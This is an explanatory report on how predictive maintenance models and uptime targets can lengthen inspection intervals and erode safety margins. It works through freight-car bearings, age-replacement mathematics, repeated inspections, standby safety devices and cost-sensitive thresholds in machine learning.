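# When maintenance prediction models trade safety margins for availability

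## How maintenance is timed and what prediction models add

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data and operating records to estimate when a machine part will fail, and times inspections and repairs by that estimate. It appeals to airlines, railroads and energy companies because it could reduce their maintenance costs. *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) puts maintenance at up to 20% of an airline's direct operating costs and notes that most scheduled inspections find no defect.

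Operators often judge the gain by availability, also called uptime, which is the share of time a machine is able to work:

availability = time up ÷ (time up + time down)

Operators can apply the formula differently. One may count a freight car as down while it waits for a spare wheelset, another may exclude the wait, and both can defend their figures.

Safety margin is the gap, in time or condition, between the point at which an operator takes a machine out of use and the point at which it would fail dangerously. It is harder to observe than uptime because when a part is removed before it fails, nobody learns how long it would have lasted. The uptime figure therefore may not reveal a shrinking margin until something breaks.

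### One wheel bearing under three schedules

A freight car rides on bearings in which steel rollers turn between an inner and an outer ring. Tarawneh, Montalvo and Wilson (2021) trace most pits and cracks in these bearings to tiny flaws just under the rolling surface (*Defect detection in freight railcar tapered-roller bearings using vibration techniques*). Under repeated load, cracks spread from the flaw and metal flakes off, leaving a pit called a spall that grows as the car runs.

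The simplest approach is to replace the bearing at a fixed interval. Engineers collect the ages at which many such parts failed and set the interval at the percentile that matches the risk they will accept. *An Analysis of Barriers Preventing the Widespread Adoption of Predictive and Prescriptive Maintenance* (Teubert, Pohya and Gorospe, 2023) gives the example of a centrifugal pump. An operator who accepts a 1% chance of failure rebuilds the pump after 17 months, so 99 pumps in 100 are rebuilt before they would have failed. A freight bearing has a nominal life of at least three million kilometres, and a railroad would choose its replacement distance from the same kind of curve. The railroad would scrap many sound bearings, but it would have set a numerical limit on the risk before looking at any particular bearing.

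Under condition-based maintenance, the measured state of the part triggers the work. For bearings, the usual measurement is temperature, taken as the train passes by infrared sensors beside the track, known as hot-box or hot-bearing detectors. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Wayside Detector System Study* (2026) gives typical alarm limits of 170°F (94.4°C) above the surrounding air or 95°F (52.8°C) above the bearing at the other end of the same axle.

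How well this works depends on warning time, the time from when a defect first becomes detectable to when the part fails. Engineers call it the P–F interval, for potential and functional failure. Checks have to be closer together than that, and Reliabilityweb's guide for maintenance engineers, *RCM on condition task interval determination*, gives half the warning time as the usual rule. Bearings heat up late in their decline, and once one reaches a critical temperature it can fail in as little as three minutes, according to the Minnesota Department of Transportation. A train at 50 mph covers two and a half miles in that time, while US detectors are about 25 miles apart on average.

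Before the 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, one detector recorded the failing bearing at 103°F above the surrounding air temperature, and the next, 19 miles on, recorded it at 253°F above, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ 2023 1813* (2024). The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* reports that the axle was about to fail by the time of the second reading. The detectors used fixed temperature limits, not a learned model.

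Predictive maintenance adds a forecast. Montalvo, Tarawneh and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the Outer Ring Defect Size and Remaining Service Life*, built a forecasting method for the bearing's outer ring on laboratory rigs. An accelerometer measures the vibration level V, in multiples of the acceleration of gravity (g). A curve that the team fitted to more than a decade of tests links V to the spall's area A in square centimetres:

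V = 35.93 − 33.44 e^(−0.02295 A)

The team then divides the area the spall has yet to cover by a growth rate to get the bearing's remaining useful life (RUL), the distance it has left. They set the end of life at a spall of 183.64 cm², which is half of the raceway, the track on which the rollers run. They chose this end point without running bearings to failure.

In one test the vibration reached 9.1 g, which corresponds to a spall of 9.59 cm² on the curve. The team took the bearing apart and measured 9.0 cm². The spall would need about 267,000 km to cover half the raceway at the fastest growth rate in their records, or about 1,580,000 km at the average rate in this test. The bearing ran 48.2°C above the surrounding air, less than the 66.0°C they expected of a healthy bearing in the same conditions, so a hot-box detector would not have flagged it.

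The team then ran the same bearing for another 31,295 km on a second rig. The spall grew to about 21 cm², at roughly 3.5 times the earlier average rate. If growth continued at that pace, the half-raceway point would be about 457,000 km from the first reading, and the estimate of 1,580,000 km would be a late prediction, meaning one that overstates the remaining life. The error would probably be due to faster growth in larger spalls. In the team's records, spalls above 13 cm² grow on average more than three times as fast as smaller ones, so an average taken while the damage is small tends to overstate the life left. The rigs kept the spall under the heaviest load, so distances in ordinary service may be longer.

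### From reading to decision

A prediction model takes in sensor readings, usage (distance, load and expected future use) and repair records. It outputs an alarm, a probability of failure within some period, or an estimate of remaining useful life (RUL). A person or another program then has to turn that output into an instruction to inspect.

Meissner and colleagues distinguish an alert, which calls for a closer look, from an alarm, which calls for repair. Engineers setting the alert level weigh their confidence in the forecast, the lead time for spare parts, and the upcoming operating schedule. Business considerations therefore influence the alert level before anyone decides about a particular part.

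On US freight railroads, the response to a fault depends on its urgency. For a hot bearing, the Minnesota Department of Transportation describes a radio message to the crew, who may have to stop, inspect the axle from the ground and decide with the operations center whether the train can move. Slower deterioration is recorded in a shared industry database with four alert levels. At the lowest level, the car's owner receives a notice. At the next, a workshop may make the repair if the car is already in for something else. The car keeps running in the meantime, which is reasonable while damage grows slowly, but this becomes a deferral once the repair is overdue.

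Software can take over more of this work. Some programs already recommend a maintenance plan as well as making a forecast, and the European Union's aviation regulator classifies AI systems on a scale from tools that analyse data to systems whose actions no user can override. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) separates the forecast from the rule for acting on it, but scores the two together by the long-run maintenance cost per unit of time. For an operator, this score is a more useful test than forecast accuracy alone, but it doesn't account for any harm left out of the cost figure.

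A model or inspection can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a developing failure that goes unreported, and a false alarm, or false positive, is a warning about a sound part. The miss rate is the share of all faults that are missed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all fault-free cases that trigger a warning. For models that estimate remaining life, Meissner and colleagues class a late prediction as a false negative and an early one as a false positive. A late prediction can lead to catastrophe, while an early one mainly costs money.

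Hot-box detectors miss some defective bearings and lead railroads to remove some sound ones. Tarawneh and colleagues, who are developing a rival onboard sensor, attribute 124 missed bearings in the United States and Canada between 2010 and 2018 to inconsistent temperature readings, and 117 of those ended in derailments. Some railroads also remove bearings that are only running warmer than average. About 40% of the bearings taken out of service between 2001 and 2007 had no discernible defect. Still, axle- and bearing-related accidents have fallen by 81% since the 1980s, and the Minnesota Department of Transportation calls the detectors a key factor in that decline.

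### How availability can rise while the margin shrinks

This illustration uses the laboratory bearing at its 9.1 g reading. It assumes that the car covers 400 km a day and that changing a wheelset puts the car out of service for two days. It also assumes that the spall keeps growing at the faster rate and covers half the raceway after 457,000 km.

| Bearing comes off after | Availability, from reading to end of repair | Margin left |
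|---|---|---|
| 267,000 km | 99.70% | 190,000 km |
| 400,000 km | 99.80% | 57,000 km |
| 1,580,000 km | 99.95%, if nothing breaks | none; 1,123,000 km too late |

The sensor, the curve and the spall are the same in every row. Waiting until 400,000 km instead of 267,000 km raises availability by 0.1 percentage points but reduces the safety margin by 70%. If all goes well, this loss of margin doesn't appear in the operator's uptime figures.

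The question is whether, and under what conditions, a model trained or judged on availability leads operators to defer inspections until the risk of a dangerous failure exceeds what they or their regulator had accepted. Longer intervals alone would not prove this, because monitoring that gives more warning time may let an operator inspect less often at the same risk. Regulators sometimes grant permission to do so, called a maintenance credit. The evidence has to show that the risk increased, or that nobody could have known whether it had.

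A planned outage lowers the uptime figure on the day it happens, but a missed defect affects the figure rarely and late. The figure never includes the injuries or chemical spills that may follow. Meissner and colleagues describe a similar problem with human mistakes in maintenance, whose consequences are often slow to appear, so organizations learn little from them.

### Bad forecasts, bad objectives and ignored warnings

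When a part fails after a postponed inspection, the model may simply have predicted badly. The estimate of 1,580,000 km is an example of this kind of error, which better data or a more cautious growth rate would correct.

An accurate model can also serve an objective that leaves out the harm. If an operator knows the bearing will reach its limit at 457,000 km and runs it to 400,000 km because only uptime counts, the problem is the objective, not the forecast. A more accurate model would let that operator run the bearing even closer to its limit.

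Teubert and colleagues observe that maintenance staff will ignore even an accurate prediction if they do not trust it, and that trusting a method beyond what it can do leads to unexpected failures. Frequent warnings can make staff more likely to ignore them. Railroads typically limit radio messages to readings above a set threshold so that crews do not tire of them.

To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs the forecast, the objective behind the maintenance plan, and a log of what people did after each warning. Accidents tend to involve more than one of these causes. For the East Palestine derailment, the NTSB cited the difficulty of measuring temperature inside a bearing, the railroad's operating procedures, and the spacing of its detectors.

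No investigation has yet documented an accident in which a deployed model had learned to defer inspections. The most similar accidents involved human decisions, fixed alarm thresholds and fleet statistics. They show directly what harm deferral can cause, but provide only indirect evidence about learned models.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Aviation has been slow to adopt prediction models. Meissner and colleagues find that they are used mostly for non-critical tasks or to avoid unplanned groundings. The main obstacle they describe is regulatory. Detailed guidance exists for helicopters, though it excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Large airplanes have no equivalent. US guidance on aircraft health monitoring lists what an approved system must cover but leaves manufacturers to work out how to prove compliance. Airlines must also be free to opt out, so traditional inspections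 have to remain available.

Teubert and colleagues spoke with 24 specialists and found five barriers to predictive maintenance: regulation, the difficulty of prediction, the cost of adoption, uncertainty about the benefit, and poor or inaccessible data. Models that do well in the laboratory often do poorly in operation. The researchers also judged that much of what companies called predictive maintenance in 2023 was simple trend-watching or condition monitoring.

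Jet engines are the exception. Their manufacturers typically maintain them for a fixed price per flight hour and keep whatever they save. This gives manufacturers an incentive to forecast well, but also to reduce workshop visits regardless of how good the forecasts are. However, an engine failure would cost them a lot too.

Outside aviation, Teubert and colleagues mention some success with wind turbines and in the oil and gas industry, where conditions are more repeatable. Railroads have been moving from time-based to condition-based maintenance, and North America had more than 6,000 hot-box detectors by 2019. Their readings are of limited use for planning because a bearing often triggers the alarm too soon after it first becomes unusually warm. Federal inspectors who examined more than 2,600 detectors found faults related to the detectors' own maintenance at about 4.6% of sites. Outsiders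 have difficulty finding out how well the detectors perform in a given state. When the Minnesota Department of Transportation asked railroads for detector locations, performance and costs, the railroads withheld the details as sensitive.

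## Why maximizing uptime can lengthen the interval between inspections

For the freight bearing, waiting longer raised uptime by a tenth of a percentage point but used up most of the safety margin. Age-replacement theory, the branch of reliability mathematics that calculates when to replace a part that still works, shows that this trade-off is general. The theory is decades older than learned prediction models and applies to any planner, human or software, that considers only uptime.

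In *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, Barlow and Hunter (1960) called a maintenance policy optimal if it maximized the fraction of time a machine was running over the long term. They showed that the same policy also minimizes cost if each outage is assigned a suitable cost. One can therefore calculate the cost of a failure implied by an uptime target.

### The price of a failure, in hours

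Suppose a machine stops for t_p hours when its operator replaces a part on schedule, and for t_f hours when the part fails first. R(t) is the chance that a new part is still working at age t, and F(t) = 1 − R(t) is the chance that it has failed. The operator replaces the part at age T or when it fails, whichever comes first, and a new cycle begins. On average, each cycle contains

running time U(T) = ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt

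downtime D(T) = t_p·R(T) + t_f·F(T)

and over many cycles the availability settles at

A(T) = U / (U + D) = 1 / (1 + D/U)

Availability is therefore highest where D/U, the downtime per running hour, is lowest. If a planned replacement costs c_p and a failure costs c_f, the cost per running hour is (c_p·R + c_f·F) / U, the same expression with money in place of hours. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* (Nakagawa, 2005) uses this match to apply every result about cost to availability. The cost formula is still standard. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) uses it with the usual assumption that c_f exceeds c_p, because an unexpected failure may bring extra losses.

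In either version, the best T depends on the two costs only through their ratio. Maximizing uptime therefore counts one failure as equal to t_f/t_p planned outages. An injury or a chemical spill affects the result only through the hours of downtime it causes.

Let h(T) be the failure rate, the chance per hour that a part which has reached age T fails. Running the part for one more hour adds an expected h(T)·(t_f − t_p) hours of downtime. Waiting improves the uptime figure as long as this is less than D/U, the average downtime per running hour. The best T is where the two are equal, provided that the failure rate keeps rising and eventually gets high enough to reach that point.

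### A worked example

Take a part whose life follows a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for parts that wear out, with shape 3 and scale 1,000 hours:

R(t) = e^(−(t/1000)³)

The average life is 893 hours. A planned replacement takes 10 hours and a failure takes 40, four times as long. Under the condition above, the best replacement interval is about 554 hours. At that age, running for one more hour adds an expected 0.028 hours of downtime, or about 100 seconds, which equals the average downtime per hour of running. About 16% of parts fail before that age.

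Now suppose the operator judges a failure to be as bad as 400 planned outages because it can injure people. The best interval drops to about 108 hours, and the chance of failure per cycle to 0.13%. The table compares these two intervals with some alternatives, including one that applies the 1% limit the pump operator accepted in the previous section. Availability in every row is based on the actual outages of 10 and 40 hours.

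| Replace at | Reason for the choice | Chance of failure first | Failures per 10,000 running hours | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 h | A failure counts as 400 planned outages | 0.13% | 0.12 | 91.5% |
| 216 h | At most 1% of parts may fail | 1.0% | 0.47 | 95.4% |
| 400 h | For comparison | 6.2% | 1.6 | 97.1% |
| 554 h | Highest uptime | 16% | 2.9 | 97.3% |
| Never | Run every part to failure | 100% | 11.2 | 95.7% |

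An operator who lengthens the inspection interval from 108 to 554 hours gains nearly six percentage points of availability but has 25 times as many failures per running hour. This is sensible if the failures are harmless, but if they can kill, the operator has gained uptime by increasing the risk of death, which the availability column doesn't show.

The uptime curve is also very flat near its peak. Replacing parts at 400 hours instead of 554 lowers uptime by only about a quarter of a percentage point and prevents almost half of the failures. A manager would probably never notice the lost uptime in a few months of records, and might well accept it if asked. An optimizer that maximizes uptime will always choose 554 hours over 400.

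An uptime target can also shorten intervals. An operator who was replacing these parts at 700 hours would have to replace them sooner to raise uptime. The target lengthens the interval when someone had set it shorter than the one that maximizes uptime because of the harm a failure could do, as is usual for safety-critical parts.

The calculated interval also depends on whether the operator counts the wait for a spare as downtime. If that wait takes up 20 of the 40 hours after a failure and the operator leaves it out, the cost ratio falls from 4 to 2. The optimal interval then rises to about 810 hours. At that interval, 41% of parts fail before their scheduled replacement, and there are about 5.8 failures per 10,000 running hours, twice as many as before. A real improvement in repair times would have the same effect on the interval. Faster recovery is good in itself, but it reduces the downtime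 from each failure, so the interval that maximizes uptime allows more failures.

Academic examples can have the same gap. *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (2026) uses defibrillators as one of its cases. It sets the cost of a planned replacement at 300 and of a replacement after failure at 1,200, again a ratio of 4. The higher figure may be a fair price for the replacement work, but it is hard to see how it could cover the harm to a patient whose defibrillator does not fire.

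### When a failed part is as quick to swap as a sound one

Some equipment has modules that take a technician the same time to replace whether or not they have failed. Then t_f = t_p, and the downtime per cycle is t_p regardless of the interval. The running time per cycle grows with T, so availability rises with every postponement, and the best policy for availability is never to replace a part before it fails. If replacing a failed part takes less time than a planned replacement, perhaps because the planned job includes extra checks, the case for waiting is even stronger.

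This holds however steeply the failure rate rises with age and however badly a failure harms people nearby. A better forecast of the failure date would not change it either, because acting on the forecast would gain no uptime. For such a part, an operator has to account for safety separately, either through a much larger penalty for failure or through a hard limit on risk that the optimizer may not exceed, whatever the saving.

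This analysis assumes that the planner knows the distribution of lifetimes and that every planned outage leaves the part as good as new. Real schedules are more complicated, and the mathematics cannot show how often operators follow an uptime target this far. It does show that even a planner with perfect knowledge of R(t) would reach these intervals.

### What deferral does to repeated inspections

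Unlike a replacement, an inspection can miss a defect, which then keeps growing. Maintenance planners therefore try to fit several inspections into the time between when a defect becomes detectable and when it causes a failure.

If each inspection finds a defect with probability p, and inspections are independent, then n inspections all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 90%, three inspections miss one defect in a thousand, two miss one in a hundred, and one misses one in ten. The next table assumes a warning time of 900 hours and a two-hour outage for each inspection.

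| Inspection interval | Looks within the warning time | Defects missed | Availability lost to inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 h | 3 | 0.1% | 0.66% |
| 450 h | 2 | 1% | 0.44% |
| 900 h | 1 | 10% | 0.22% |
| 1,200 h | 1 or none | 32.5% | 0.17% |

Lengthening the inspection interval from 300 to 900 hours raises availability by less than half a percentage point and multiplies missed defects by 100. In the last row, a quarter of defects appear and progress to failure between two inspections, so no inspection can catch them. The final increase in the interval adds about a twentieth of a percentage point of availability and more than triples the missed defects.

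Aircraft engineers use this arithmetic in damage tolerance, an approach that assumes parts have cracks and relies on inspectors to find them before they become critical. The US military bulletin *EN-SB-12-003* tells engineers to assume, after every inspection, that a flaw just below the reliably detectable size remains in the part. They calculate how long that flaw would take to grow to its critical size and set the next inspection well within that time. They often use half the growth time, which allows a second inspection if the first one misses the flaw.

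The first inspection needs a different starting point because no one has looked at the part in service yet. The FAA (1998), the US aviation regulator, described timing this inspection by the growth of a crack from a manufacturing defect that the factory would probably miss. Crack growth is also less predictable in service than in a laboratory, so AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, part of a design handbook for damage tolerance, requires a structure to survive longer than the planned inspection interval.

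This extra time is a safety margin, but it looks like waste to someone who considers only uptime. Most inspections in such a program find nothing. An operator who skips every second inspection will usually still find nothing for years, and availability will improve.

### When one miss makes the next more likely

The multiplication works only if the looks are independent, and often they are not. Suppose that 5% of defects are where the inspection method cannot detect them, such as behind a fastener. The method finds 94.7% of the others, so its overall detection rate is still 90%. Three looks now miss 5% of defects instead of 0.1%, and more looks of the same kind would barely help.

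Engineers who design safety systems have a similar problem with redundant equipment. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand analyze a system of three sensors that works as long as at least two of them do. They assume that a tenth of each sensor's dangerous failures come from a cause that disables all three together. That tenth accounts for about 87% of the system's probability of failing when needed. The same reasoning applies by analogy to repeated inspections. Once independent errors are rare, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from shared ones.

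The freight bearing in the previous section, which ran cool despite its spall, had a defect of this sort. Twenty hot-box detectors along the route would probably all have missed it. If a sensor or prediction model can't detect a certain kind of damage, checking the same sensor every minute is no more likely to find that damage than checking it once.

Dependence between inspections makes deferral look less harmful in relative terms. With the 5% blind spot, cutting three inspections to one doubles the misses, from 5% to 10%, instead of multiplying them by 100. But even before the cut, the program was missing 50 times as many faults as its planners believed. The remedy is to add a second method that fails for different reasons, such as a vibration sensor alongside a temperature sensor.

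The FAA does not accept repeated inspection alone for some kinds of damage. Widespread fatigue damage, in which many small cracks start at about the same time, can weaken a structure before any single crack is large enough to find reliably. The FAA's *AC 25.571-1D* requires the manufacturer to show that such damage is unlikely within the airplane's approved service limit. If parts must be replaced or modified to meet this requirement, inspections may supplement that work but cannot substitute for it.

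### Standby equipment

The failures discussed so far stop the machine, and the operator notices them. A shutdown valve or an overfill sensor, by contrast, sits idle until an emergency, and if it fails in the meantime, the plant keeps running. Only a test or a real emergency will reveal the fault.

Let λ be the rate of such hidden dangerous failures per hour, and τ the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the device has failed is close to zero. It then climbs almost in a straight line to about λτ just before the next test, so on average

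probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ / 2

Doubling the test interval doubles the probability that a device will fail to respond in an emergency. Lundteigen and Rausand use a device with a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. It would fail to respond to about 0.9% of emergencies if tested once a year, and about 1.8% if tested every two years. If each test shuts the plant for eight hours, the longer interval adds about 0.05 percentage points to availability.

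Deferring an inspection increases the probability of failure by a larger factor when devices are redundant. For two independent devices where either one is enough, the formula for this probability is (λτ)²/3, so doubling the interval quadruples it. The probability is still much lower than for a single device, at least until shared causes of failure dominate.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's safety regulator, HSE, restricts the single-device formula to equipment that faces at most one emergency a year and no more than two per test interval. It also assumes that repairs are short compared with the interval. An operator who keeps lengthening τ can therefore breach the conditions under which the formula holds.

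It is hard to tell from test records when the interval between tests has become too long. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that the device in the example would pass about 56 annual tests before failing one. A site with 25 of these devices could expect a failed test about every two years. A manager with only one could easily think the tests pointless, and a model trained on that device's history could easily assign them little value.

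An uptime target would remove them altogether if the outage after an accident did not count. If it does count, there is a best interval. Testing costs t_test/τ hours of downtime per hour, and accidents cost (λτ/2)·d·C, where d is the number of emergencies per hour and C is the outage after one that the device fails to stop. The total is lowest at

τ = √(2·t_test / (λ·d·C))

With an eight-hour test, one emergency every ten years and a 1,000-hour outage after an accident, testing about every three years maximizes uptime. If the operator counts the harm and treats the accident as 100 times as bad as the outage alone, the best interval falls to a tenth of that, less than four months. An operator who ignores the harm would therefore test a tenth as often as needed, and the device would be ten times as likely, on average, to fail in an emergency.

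Another way to deal with standby equipment is to change the objective, as Nakagawa does for a generator that must be able to run through a power cut. In his numerical example, the generator lasts ten units of time on average, and a repair and a planned overhaul each take one. Since the two outages are equally long, maximizing uptime would mean never overhauling the generator before it fails. If the aim is instead for the generator to be working when the power fails and to keep running for five more units, the best time for an overhaul is after 7.3 units. In this example, the overhaul raises the chance of success only modestly, from 50.2% to 51.7%.

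### When uptime and safety agree

Maximizing uptime often protects safety too, because serious failures tend to cause long outages. If a failure in the Weibull example stopped the machine for 4,000 hours instead of 40, the cost ratio would be 400, and maximizing uptime would lead to the same 108-hour interval as the safety price did. A power plant that would wait months for a new turbine has a strong reason to inspect the old one, even if its managers consider only availability. Maximizing uptime is most dangerous when failures are nominally quick to repair, or when they harm someone other than the machine's owner.

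Fewer interventions can sometimes improve both safety and availability, because maintenance staff can damage sound parts, reassemble them wrongly, or install new ones with defects. In 1943, two British squadrons at Ballykelly in Northern Ireland had about 40 Liberator aircraft, of which only about 20 were ready to fly at any time. *The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness* (Ignizio, 2010) describes how the biologist C. H. Waddington and other operational researchers plotted the aircraft's repairs against flying time since the last scheduled inspection. Repairs jumped just after an inspection, then settled at about six per ten flying hours. They had not started to rise again when the next inspection was due, after 40 to 50 hours.

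Waddington concluded that inspection was "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs". The military lengthened the intervals and improved the procedures, and the effective size of the fleet grew by more than 60%. Because several things changed at once, the growth cannot be attributed entirely to the longer intervals. The figures cover repairs and readiness to fly, so they are much better evidence about uptime than about fatal accidents.

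Civil aviation came to a related conclusion a generation later. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, Nowlan and Heap (1978) used United Airlines' records to examine whether older parts failed more often. According to Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns*, a guide to their report, about 89% of the items had no age at which failures began to climb, and only 6% had a pronounced wear-out phase. For many complex items, a scheduled overhaul raised the overall failure rate because it brought back the early failures typical of newly assembled equipment.

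This agrees with age-replacement theory. If the failure rate does not rise with age, early replacement gains nothing at any cost ratio, and it does harm if the work introduces faults. Efficient Plant's *When Increasing the PM Period Improves Reliability* (2010) describes a circuit breaker whose failures clustered soon after maintenance, so maintaining it more often made it fail more often.

Nowlan and Heap's result, however, counts against taking equipment apart at a fixed age, not against looking for cracks or testing standby devices, which they treated as separate tasks with their own criteria. They also kept strict life limits for parts whose failure would be critical, where test data could support those limits. Their percentages describe one airline's parts in the 1960s. Later studies in Sweden and the US Navy found similar patterns in different proportions, with 8% to 23% of failures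 related to age.

Evidence on accidents is more recent. In *Quantifying the Risk of Accidents and Serious Incidents Due to Maintenance*, Scarpazza and Hutter (2025) analyzed events involving US light aircraft between 2008 and 2024. Nobody records how many uneventful hours these aircraft fly at each point after an inspection, so Scarpazza and Hutter used accidents due only to human error as a substitute, assuming these are equally likely at any time since the last inspection. They compared these accidents with those due only to the aircraft.

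In the first hour after an inspection, the risk from the aircraft was 33.8% above the baseline. It returned to the baseline after 31 hours, reached its lowest point at 188 hours and was above the baseline again from 327 hours. In AOPA's *Quantifying maintenance risk* (2025), Mike Busch argues from these figures that light aircraft would be safer with an inspection interval of perhaps 300 hours or two years than with the mandatory 100-hour or annual inspection.

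The finding about the first hours is plausible and fits the older evidence. The case for 300 hours is weaker because training and rental aircraft rarely go beyond 100 hours between inspections, and most private owners fly too little to do so. The later part of the curve therefore comes from an unusual group of aircraft, which may be better maintained. The assumption about human error is also questionable, since pilots may fly more carefully just after maintenance, or be out of practice if the aircraft was in the workshop for weeks.

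### When fewer inspections are safer

A longer interval reduces danger if the inspections it eliminates would have introduced more dangerous faults than they caught. Suppose that, in the earlier example with a 900-hour warning time, defects arise once every 100,000 hours and one inspection in 5,000 introduces an equally dangerous fault that goes unnoticed. Inspecting every 300 hours then leads to 0.68 dangerous failures per million hours, nearly all caused by the inspections. The rate falls to 0.54 at 450 hours but rises to 1.22 at 900 hours, because each defect then gets only one inspection before it causes a failure, and too many are missed.

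Both extensions raise availability, but the first makes the machine safer and the second more than doubles the danger. An operator who wants to stop at 450 hours needs to know the detection rate, the warning time, and how often maintenance itself causes dangerous faults, none of which are in an uptime record.

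## How the cost of errors enters training

In the previous section's examples, the planner already knew how long parts last and how often inspections miss a defect. A prediction model has to estimate these from data, and its developers have to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. They can put that cost ratio into the rule for acting on a forecast or into the function that training minimizes. They can also set a limit on risk that applies whatever the costs. If they do none of this, the software's defaults usually treat the two errors as equally bad.

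### The decision threshold

Suppose a model gives each part a probability p of failing before the next chance to inspect it. A needless inspection costs C_FP (for false positive), a miss costs C_FN (for false negative), and correct decisions cost nothing. Inspecting the part then costs (1 − p)·C_FP on average, and leaving it alone costs p·C_FN. The operator should inspect when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

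Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general form of this threshold and showed that the decision depends on a single number, here the cost ratio. If a miss counts as 4 needless inspections, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If it counts as 400, the threshold is 1/401, or about 0.25%.

Two operators using the same model can make different decisions about a part with a 5% probability of failure. If a missed failure costs 4 times as much as a needless inspection, leaving the part alone costs the equivalent of 0.2 inspections on average and inspecting it costs 0.95, so the first operator leaves it. If the ratio is 400, leaving it costs 20, so the second operator inspects it. With 1,000 such parts, the first operator inspects none and has about 50 failures, while the second carries out about 950 needless inspections to find about 50 faults.

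Maximizing uptime implied the ratio of 4 for the part in the previous section. Software defaults can be even less cautious. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms maximize accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. An operator who accepted that default would leave a part running at a 49% probability of failure.

Measuring costs from different starting points is another easy mistake. Elkan's example is a public dataset on bank loans, whose cost table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. The last two figures should be equal, because a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the customer is. Similarly, an inspection may stop a machine for two hours whether or not it finds a defect. If a miss costs 4 inspections in total, the threshold should be 25%, not 20%, because catching the fault would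 also have cost an inspection. If a miss costs 400 inspections, the difference is negligible.

Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, the loss from approving a fraudulent payment is the amount of the payment. A failed bearing would do more harm on a train carrying chlorine than on one carrying gravel. If the model outputs a probability of failure, the railroad can use a lower alarm threshold for the chlorine train without retraining the model.

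### Calibration and class weights

The threshold only works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the parts given a 5% probability fail. Ranking the parts correctly is not enough. Elkan says that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple family of models, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. If such a model gave our 5% part a probability of 0.1%, even the operator with the 0.25% threshold would leave it running.

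Calibration is hardest to check at the low thresholds that safety requires. Among 1,000 parts with a true failure probability of 0.25%, an operator should expect two or three failures, but there is an 8% chance of seeing none.

Small samples can also produce false certainty. A decision tree sorts parts into groups and uses the share of parts that failed in each group as the estimated probability of failure. If a group has 20 parts and no failures, the estimate is 0%, and no cost ratio would justify an inspection. Laplace smoothing, one of the remedies Elkan discusses, replaces the estimate for k failures among n parts with (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 4.5% here. With smoothing and a cost ratio of 400, a group with no failures needs at least 400 parts before the operator can skip inspecting them.

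Many developers put the costs into the training data instead. They duplicate the examples of failures, discard some examples of sound equipment, or give the failures more weight. Elkan proved that for a classifier with the default 50% threshold, the correct adjustment is to multiply the number of sound examples by C_FP/C_FN. If a missed failure costs 400 times as much as a false alarm, only one in 400 sound examples remains.

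Weighting failures in training changes what the model's output means. The odds of failure for our part are 1 to 19. With failures weighted 400 times, they become 400 to 19, and the model outputs about 95%. Comparing that with the 50% threshold leads to the right decision. But if someone applies the 0.25% threshold instead, the cost of a miss is counted twice, as if one miss cost as much as 160,000 inspections. A maintenance planner who reads the 95% as the probability of failure will find that 19 of every 20 such parts are sound, and may stop trusting the model. Dividing the output odds by 400 restores the original probability of 5%.

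Another common choice is to weight each class by its rarity. *From Data to Decision* (Ali, Prilepsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula, in which the total number of examples is divided by the product of the number of classes and the number of examples in the class. If 1% of the examples are failures, each failure counts 99 times as much as a sound part, and if 0.1% are, it counts 999 times as much. The implied cost ratio therefore depends on how rare a fault is, so a rare but harmless fault gets a higher weight than a common and deadly one.

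Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, since rebalancing has little effect on Bayesian and decision-tree methods. *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (2021) argues more generally that a calibrated model with an adjusted threshold can achieve the same result as cost-sensitive training. The widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn has a tool for tuning the threshold to given costs.

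Ali and colleagues compared the approaches on experimental data from optical communication networks. Moving the threshold improved failure detection the most, raising F1, a score that combines precision and detection rate, by up to 15.3%. It made little difference in identifying the type of failure, where generating synthetic examples worked best. F1 counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so the experiment supports adjusting the threshold but doesn't show how well any method would do at a cost ratio of 400.

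### Forecasting the remaining life

Many models forecast how many hours or flights a part has left instead of a probability of failure. The number depends on the loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes. Squared error leads a model to forecast the mean of the possible lifetimes, and absolute error leads it to forecast the median. Both penalize predicting a failure an hour too late the same as predicting it an hour too early.

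*A Methodology for Graphical Comparison of Regression Models* (Mountasir, Lafabregue and colleagues, 2026) shows that mean absolute error can hide the direction of a model's errors. One example model consistently underestimates and another consistently overestimates, yet their mean absolute errors are 9.02 and 9.34. If these were forecasts of remaining life, relying on the first model would waste some useful life, while the second would predict every failure too late.

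Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, charges a for each hour that the forecast is early and b for each hour that it is late. Suppose we raise the forecast by one hour. This saves a if the part outlasts the forecast and costs b if it does not. With F for the chance that the part fails before the forecast time, the two balance when a·(1 − F) = b·F, or

F = a / (a + b)

This is the same fraction as in the decision threshold. If a late hour costs 99 times as much as an early one, the best forecast is the 1st percentile, the time before which only 1% of parts fail.

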